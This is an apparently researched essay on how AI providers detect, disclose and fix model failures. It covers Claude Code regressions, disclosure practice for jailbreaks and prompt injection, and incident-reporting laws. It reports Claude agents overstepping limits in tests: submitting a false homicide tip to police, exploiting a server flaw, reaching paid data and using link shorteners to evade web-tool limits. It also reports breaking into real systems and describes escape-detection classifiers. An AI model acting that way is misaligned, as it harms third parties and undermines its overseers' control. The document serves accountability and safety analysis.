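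Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On March 4, it lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company changed it back to high.

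Anthropic arguably failed at triage. It had seen the complaints and knew what it had changed, but for about a month it treated the complaints mainly as a sign that users hadn't noticed the setting.

The second change, on March 26, was meant to save users money. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. If someone returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had started the work, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also kept the system from reusing cached text that it had already processed, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

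The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

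On April 16, two days after Nolan's article, Anthropic introduced the third fault, a new line in the system prompt that told Claude to limit text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, however, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

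A drop that small is almost impossible for one person to detect. If Claude's task completion rate falls from 60% to 57%, a tester needs about 4,200 tasks under each prompt to detect the fall by the usual standards. Comparing the same tasks under both prompts reduces that number, but it is still far more than a customer could run, so the provider has to run tests of that size itself.

Anthropic also wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." That is accurate only if "models" excludes the settings around them, because the company had knowingly accepted slightly worse results when it lowered the default effort. It had told users about the change inside the product. But less thinking also uses less computing power, and readers can't tell from the post-mortem whether that influenced the decision. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been transparent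 and said it had documented the causes "in full".

Anthropic tested one of its promised remedies, an automated code reviewer, on the change that had introduced the reasoning bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, and the engineers already understood it well enough to know which code was relevant. Anthropic did not report how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged. The company's other promises included broader evaluations for every system prompt change, gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality, and having more staff use the public version of Claude Code.

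In both cases, Anthropic wrote that early complaints had been hard to distinguish from normal variation and that its evaluations had missed the problem. The 2025 faults were in the systems that run the models, while the 2026 faults were in the product built on top, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains. Better server monitoring would not have caught a bad default setting, so, as with Grok, a fix designed for one cause did little to prevent the next failure.

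### The police tip that nobody noticed

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

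Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Police officials met with company representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

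Anthropic notified the police 81 days after Claude submitted the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites TechCrunch in reporting that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If so, Anthropic took at least 62 days to notice the tip and at most 19 more to notify the police. Most of the delay was therefore a failure to notice, which Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, and others could easily miss in describing months without word from the company. Even so, 19 days would be a long wait before telling the police about a false lead in a murder case, since Anthropic could have told them before it finished searching for other incidents.

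Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after the notification. Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and attributed most of the behavior to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

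*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report doesn't say how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behavior occurred, and that nobody outside Anthropic had verified the findings. The police statement is a partial exception because it independently confirms that the tip existed and went no further. Anthropic did not name most of the other organizations, partly at their request, so readers can't ask them for their version.

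Most of these cases came from a review of old transcripts that Anthropic began in July, starting with cybersecurity tests. In these tests, models attack practice systems that are supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that such a search can miss incidents. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff realized that the scan had skipped a set of tests that also had internet access. Those tests contained a fourth incident, from January.

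Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about one time in 16, and staff who already know what those four look like may design a search that is especially likely to find them.

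*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built after the cybersecurity incidents. If a model seems to be escaping its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case in the October report. Those cases were already known, so, like retesting a famous prompt after adding a filter, the result doesn't show whether the tools would catch new ones. Cutting off internet access contains the problem during tests but doesn't reduce Claude's tendency to work around obstacles. Only changes to training could do that, and Anthropic says it is making them but hasn't yet shown that they work.

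### Public complaint as a detection system

The dates below come from company accounts and press reports. A first signal is the earliest known sign someone could have acted on, whether or not anyone did.

| Failure | First signal | Acknowledgment | Containment | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Expert testers' doubts before April 24, 2025; public complaints within days of release | April 27 | New system prompt April 27; rollback from April 28 | April 29 and May 2 |
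| Grok on South Africa | May 14, 2025 | May 15 | Apparently May 14 | May 15 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 8, 2025 | July 8 | July 8 | July 12 |
| Worse answers from Claude | Early August 2025 | By early September | September 4 to 16 | September 17 |
| Claude Code | Early March 2026 | April 23 at the latest | April 7, 10 and 20 | April 23 |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026, in Anthropic's own transcripts | October 7, to the police | October 9 at the latest | October 9 |

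In the first five cases, public complaints arrived before the provider had contained the failure, and they seem to have helped. Anthropic said Claude Code users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". The company's own reviews, tests and staff had all missed the reasoning bug. Users do things that testers don't think of, such as leaving a session open over lunch. A complaint to Anthropic from the operator of one of the link-shortening services also contributed to the October report. xAI limited Grok's image tools in January 2026 after a wave of complaints.

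After users complained, OpenAI and xAI contained their failures within days or hours, while Anthropic took weeks both times. Anthropic isn't necessarily worse at handling incidents, because its failures were harder to recognize and diagnose. One screenshot of a chatbot praising Hitler is enough to show that something is badly wrong, but a model that is working normally can still produce a poor piece of code. OpenAI and xAI also knew which recent change to suspect or could turn the bot off, whereas Anthropic had to separate several faults that affected different users at different times.

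Selective publication is a serious problem for any general conclusion drawn from post-mortems. Suppose a provider has 100 faults in a year, catches 95 before customers notice and publishes post-mortems only for the five that customers find. Every post-mortem will describe a fault found through public complaints, so someone reading only those accounts would conclude that internal detection hardly works. The October report is unusual because Anthropic described failures that few people outside the company had noticed. It gives the opposite impression, since Anthropic found nearly all of them through an internal search.

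Complaints may also matter more as pressure than as information. OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before the public could try it. After launch, the company monitored both user feedback and its own signals, and it hasn't said which persuaded it to act. If a provider already knows about a problem, a viral post may make it seem more urgent without giving the engineers new information. Outside observers can't distinguish this from a case where the post alerted the provider to the problem.

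Some failures produce no complaints because the people affected don't know about them. The false tip went to a spam folder, so the police never saw it, and it would probably have gone unnoticed if Anthropic hadn't searched its transcripts. Other failures go unreported because users like them. People who enjoy being flattered don't report it, and they may object when it stops. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested about losing the older, warmer model that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. A provider guided only by complaints would have made opposite changes in April and August.

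Because the companies write the post-mortems, they decide how to describe the discovery. Thanking users is easy and makes a company look attentive, but it also means admitting that its own checks failed, so a company could have reason to overstate or understate the users' role. Better evidence would be a count of all serious incidents in a year, including those customers never noticed, showing whether the provider learned of each from its monitors, its staff or outsiders. Laws that require companies to report incidents to regulators could produce part of that count. It would still omit incidents the provider failed to detect, such as the January break-in that Anthropic's first scan of 141,000 transcripts missed.

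## The case for and against unannounced fixes

In 2024, the IT consultant Mark Pesce was building a tool for a legal client, using a language model to find similarities, when one of his prompts made the model produce gibberish. The prompt reliably did the same to several other models. His column for The Register, *I stumbled upon LLM Kryptonite – and no one wants to fix it*, described his struggle to report the bug. In *An interesting article on the state of LLMs (and reporting bugs)*, a reader of the column, raddevus, summarized Pesce's complaint that the companies either didn't care or had nobody who knew enough to see that the bug could be severe. Later that year, Pesce wrote that a few of the chatbots seemed to have changed without notice.

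The companies had some excuse, since a chatbot that babbles wastes a user's time but doesn't obviously endanger anyone. But the output of the repeat-a-word prompt also looked like nonsense, and some of it was training data. A company that dismisses gibberish as harmless could miss a similar leak, although nothing suggests that Pesce's prompt caused one.

In *Training Data Vomit* (2026), a researcher claims that an input of 1.5 million characters broke Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that Google dismissed the report as "intended behavior" and then silently fixed the problem. Only the researcher's account is available. Google could have honestly decided that the behavior was not a security flaw but still wanted to stop it, or an unrelated update could have stopped it.

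### How silence could leave a flaw in place

The argument against silent patches has four steps.

1. The provider's change stops only the example that people reported.
2. The cause is still there.
3. Once the example stops working, outsiders lose their evidence and the provider is under less pressure to do more.
4. Users, deployers and rival providers with the same flaw therefore stay exposed.

OpenAI's first filter for repeated words was narrow in this way, since Dropbox still found inputs that got past it. But some fixes generalize, including defenses trained on a single example of each type of jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite such methods to dispute Google's view that these problems need long-term work. Companies can make both narrow and broad fixes with or without an announcement, so silence alone is not evidence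 that a fix is narrow.

A provider may also use a block to gain time for a deeper repair, but outsiders can't tell whether the block is temporary unless the provider says so. An announcement gives people a promise they can check, but the company may not keep it. Google's photo app still blocked the word "gorilla" eight years after the company promised better image recognition.

An unannounced fix removes only some of the evidence. Screenshots remain online, and a paper with prompts, dates and failure rates can be useful for years. But someone who wants to know whether a failure also occurs in Spanish, or whether it affects the API, has to run the prompt again on a version that still fails. The effect on public pressure is harder to measure. Pressure may fall after a patch because journalists can no longer reproduce the failure, but public interest in most viral posts fades within days anyway.

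The argument against unannounced fixes is strongest for people who could have protected themselves if they had been told. When Google removed its summaries about liver tests, new readers stopped seeing them, but this did not help people who had already read one and decided not to see a doctor. A notice could have reached some of them. Deployers have a similar problem if the provider patches only its own app. OpenAI blocked certain names in ChatGPT but not in its API, so businesses using the API got neither the protection nor a warning about the risk.

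Rival providers can also have the same flaw, as Pesce's prompt showed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If someone reports a shared flaw to only one company, the others may not learn of it until an attacker exploits it.

The usual objection is that announcing a flaw leads more people to exploit it. That's a good reason not to publish a working exploit, but a provider can still warn rivals and deployers privately. It can also tell users that some answers were wrong without publishing the prompt that produced them.

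### Why a provider might keep quiet

Providers rarely defend silence publicly, so most of the argument comes from their policies and from people who deal with them. The main concern is copycats. If a provider announces that it has fixed a prompt that got weapon instructions out of its model, attackers learn that such prompts exist and roughly how they work. If the fix is imperfect, some attackers will find a variant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more disclosure, but they too say that posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe until the developer has patched it.

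This argument gives a provider more reason to hide a bad patch than a good one. Attackers gain little from reading about a thorough fix, but announcing a narrow one could lead them to the gaps. A provider that never improves a narrow patch can therefore use the argument indefinitely to justify hiding it.

The concern about copycats is also weaker for a failure that has already gone viral. Anyone who wanted to try the pizza question had the wording before Google changed anything. A provider may still want to keep its filter's rules secret, but it could acknowledge the failure without revealing them.

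Another reason for silence is that providers constantly make small changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an auditor's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust the models and the software around them. Nobody would read an announcement of every adjustment, but if a provider makes 2,000 changes a year and 40 of them respond to failures that outsiders have reported, it can announce just those 40. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, so it evidently thought that this was practical.

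Legal exposure is a stronger motive, though companies are unlikely to admit it publicly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a developer may avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." They suggest this gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. To show that liability worries the industry, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, which the company stopped supporting after a public backlash. The testimony shows a general concern about lawsuits, but not that OpenAI or anyone else ignored a particular report because of it.

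Companies have a reasonable fear that an honest post-mortem will be used against them in court, while a rival that publishes nothing gives plaintiffs less evidence. But this argument concerns the company's interests, and the public has little reason to accept it. If honest reports are too risky to write, lawmakers could protect some of them from use in court so that users can still be informed.

Reading reports also takes time. A participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a software security mailing list, recalled that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to end their bug bounty because of worthless AI-written submissions. An AI provider that publicly acknowledged every reported failure might attract many more such reports. This is a reason to filter submissions carefully, but it doesn't justify hiding a fix for a failure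 that the provider has confirmed.

### Publishing later

Coordinated disclosure deals with copycats without keeping flaws secret permanently. The finder reports a flaw privately, and the company gets an agreed period, called an embargo, to fix it before the finder publishes. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can notify all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988.

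The researchers who developed the repeat-a-word attack gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. The team that extracted books from four companies' models gave those companies the same notice, and published even though its method still worked on some of the models. A firm deadline prevents a provider from postponing publication indefinitely by leaving the flaw unfixed.

An embargo protects people only while nobody else finds the flaw. As a participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* put it, a second well-meaning finder produces a duplicate report, but a malicious one produces "an in-the-wild exploit while you were carefully maintaining an embargo." If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw on any given day, the chance over 90 days is about 9%. At 1% a day, it's about 60%.

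Many chatbot flaws may be closer to the higher figure, since anyone who can type can look for them. Several people came across the repeat-a-word behavior within weeks of the researchers. A shorter embargo may therefore suit a flaw that ordinary users are likely to find, and a longer one may suit an attack that takes rare expertise. An embargo is pointless once a failure has gone viral, but the provider can still usefully publish an account of the cause and the remedy a few weeks later, once it has had time to test them.

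Some AI bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, require participants to keep quiet indefinitely. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, both OpenAI and Anthropic make participants in their programs on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the jailbreaks are resolved. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

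Anthropic has a more open program for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish the findings after coordinating the timing, and tell other affected companies, but the program doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, rather than to the severity of the risk. Pressure probably did help, but there is another possible reason to treat the two areas differently. Defenders can repair software once they learn how an attack works, whereas nobody can patch the human body against a new weapon. That could justify keeping details secret for much longer than 90 days, but not hiding how many serious jailbreaks the company received or how long it took to fix them.

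Coordinated disclosure also requires the provider to respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. xAI may have read the report and acted on it, but he had no way to know whether publishing would be safe.

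### Where AI flaws differ from software bugs

Companies that make software for people to install on their own machines need to announce security fixes so that customers will install them. The provider of a hosted chatbot doesn't need to, because it can change the chatbot for everyone overnight, as other online services can. Models with downloadable weights can't be fixed this way, because their developer can publish a better version but can't remove the old one from other people's computers.

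AI failures are also probabilistic, whereas many software bugs occur every time a program receives a particular input. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty program for safety problems in March, it therefore had to decide how reliably a prompt injection attack must work to qualify. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI set the minimum success rate at 50%.

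The cutoff keeps out flukes, but it may also exclude serious flaws. If 100,000 agents read a malicious page and the attack works on 5% of them, it hijacks 5,000 agents. That report would qualify under a rule based on expected harm, but OpenAI's staff would need many more trials to confirm it. A few attempts are enough to confirm a failure that occurs 50% of the time, but at 5% it takes about 60 attempts to have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

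The boundaries of an AI flaw are often unclear. In the database example, the program is fixed once it handles user text only as data. No comparable boundary separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, so a provider and a researcher can disagree about whether a fix is complete, whether an embargo should end, or even whether there is a flaw at all. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behavior that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and they acknowledge that deciding what to report involves value judgments. Pesce's gibberish is hard to classify under this definition because few companies have a policy against nonsensical output.

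Flaws can transfer between providers even when the companies share no code. In software, a flaw in a shared component affects the products that contain it, and the makers of those products can usually list the components they use. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's because the two companies used similar data or methods, and the only way to find out is to try it. Longpre and Appel add in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies often build models into products without telling the public, so someone who finds a flaw can't know everyone to warn.

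### Shared flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, adapts coordinated disclosure to these conditions. Some of the people who found the GPT-3.5 flaw took part, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Longpre called the current situation "a little bit of the Wild West". In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), he described reports that either disappear into a company's inbox or go out on social media to shame it, neither of which ensures a fix.

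The paper's first proposal is a standard flaw report in which the finder records the system, the time, how to reproduce the problem and which policy it violates. For bad outputs, the finder should also state how often they occur. This would help with the sampling problem, because "it failed on 14 of 50 attempts" is much more useful to an engineer than a screenshot. A dated failure rate also gives outsiders a baseline for comparison if the provider later makes a silent change.

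The second proposal is that providers accept reports on a broad range of flaws, including safety problems as well as traditional security holes. Providers would also allow anonymous reports and give good-faith researchers a safe harbor. The third is a coordination center that would send each report to the developers, deployers and agencies that need it, and publish it after a delay. The center would set the delay and handle requests for more time, so one company could not suppress a flaw that also affects others.

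Such a center's database of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for attackers, and each additional recipient could leak a report. Small developers might also struggle to process the reports. Delivering a report doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it, so the center would help most with flaws that companies are willing to fix but haven't heard about.

By late 2026, companies had adopted parts of the plan. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) had found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside testers. OpenAI's 2026 program accepts reports of some safety flaws that are not security holes, but it excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private programs. It also excludes ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Most embarrassing chatbot answers would not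 qualify. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs or have no program. Google instead directs people to feedback buttons in its products, which don't let them describe a method or track a response.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, to waive some restrictive terms of use, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them over authorized work. CyberScoop compared it to the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic and other customers, but it doesn't name any company that has adopted the new terms or promise that researchers will keep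 their accounts.

Shared distribution exists mainly as a prototype. Longpre and his coauthors built FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns a finder's answers into a report that other organizations' software can read. It has six required questions and up to 30 fields in all, compared with seven to 53 fields in the 12 existing channels they surveyed. Only three of those channels allow anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers they need details about the product to reproduce a problem, such as whether it occurred in an app or through the API, but most of the forms ask for too few.

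*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling out forms. Its reporting system, FLARE-AI, is meant to replace those forms with one submission. When it was released on July 1, however, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had contributed to its design, but that did not commit them to fixing the flaws reported through it.

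Companies may be sharing more with each other than outsiders can see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an agreement for its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to publish how much members use the agreement. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company that silently patches a model also warns the others.

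### What companies must report by law

Three laws now require, or soon will require, developers of advanced AI to tell a government about serious incidents.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
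| Reporting duty starts | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline in the code | 24 hours | 24 hours |

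In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Article 73 has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some hiring software, but these usually don't cover ordinary chatbots.

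The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a much higher threshold for most harm. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

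A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons, commits certain crimes unsupervised, or escapes control. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. Its final version became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

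A typical viral failure falls far below the American thresholds. Advice to put glue on pizza, invented login policies and flattery don't qualify, and neither does the deletion of PocketOS's database, which did far less than $1 billion in damage. Even Claude's break-ins to real computer systems don't appear to qualify, since nobody has reported injuries, unless Claude also deceived Anthropic in the way the fourth category describes.

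More failures could be reportable in the EU, because serious harm to one person is enough. If a flattering chatbot contributed to a user's death, its provider might have to report it. Grok's sexualized edits of real people, including children, are another strong candidate, because they may have broken laws that protect privacy and children's rights. The liver-test summaries are a harder case, because Google would have to learn that a patient had been seriously harmed after relying on one, and patients have no obvious way to tell the company.

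Deadlines that start at discovery do little to speed up detection, and would not have made Anthropic notice the false police tip sooner. New York's wording leaves less room for delay once staff have the facts, because the countdown can start before managers formally decide that an incident occurred.

The California and New York laws don't require a provider to tell users about an ordinary patch. Both states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and New York will do so from 2028. A company could follow both laws, fix a serious flaw and never tell the people it affected. There are good reasons to keep some details confidential, and companies may report more candidly if rivals can't read their reports.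 But outsiders won't be able to use the summaries to match an incident to a particular product.

The penalties are modest for the largest companies. California's maximum is $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California also lets members of the public report critical incidents through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These reports could reveal incidents a company has missed or concealed, but only those that meet the same high threshold.

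The US Federal Trade Commission can ask about much less serious failures, because it enforces general rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from the two companies, reportedly including records of safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands are part of an investigation and don't establish that either company broke the law.

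Such records could show when staff first learned of a failure, whether they knew a patch was narrow, and whether the company's public explanation matched what its engineers believed. They could also strengthen the incentive to write less down, since an investigator may obtain any internal note. A legal duty to keep incident records would limit that incentive, but the FTC can demand only records a company has kept.
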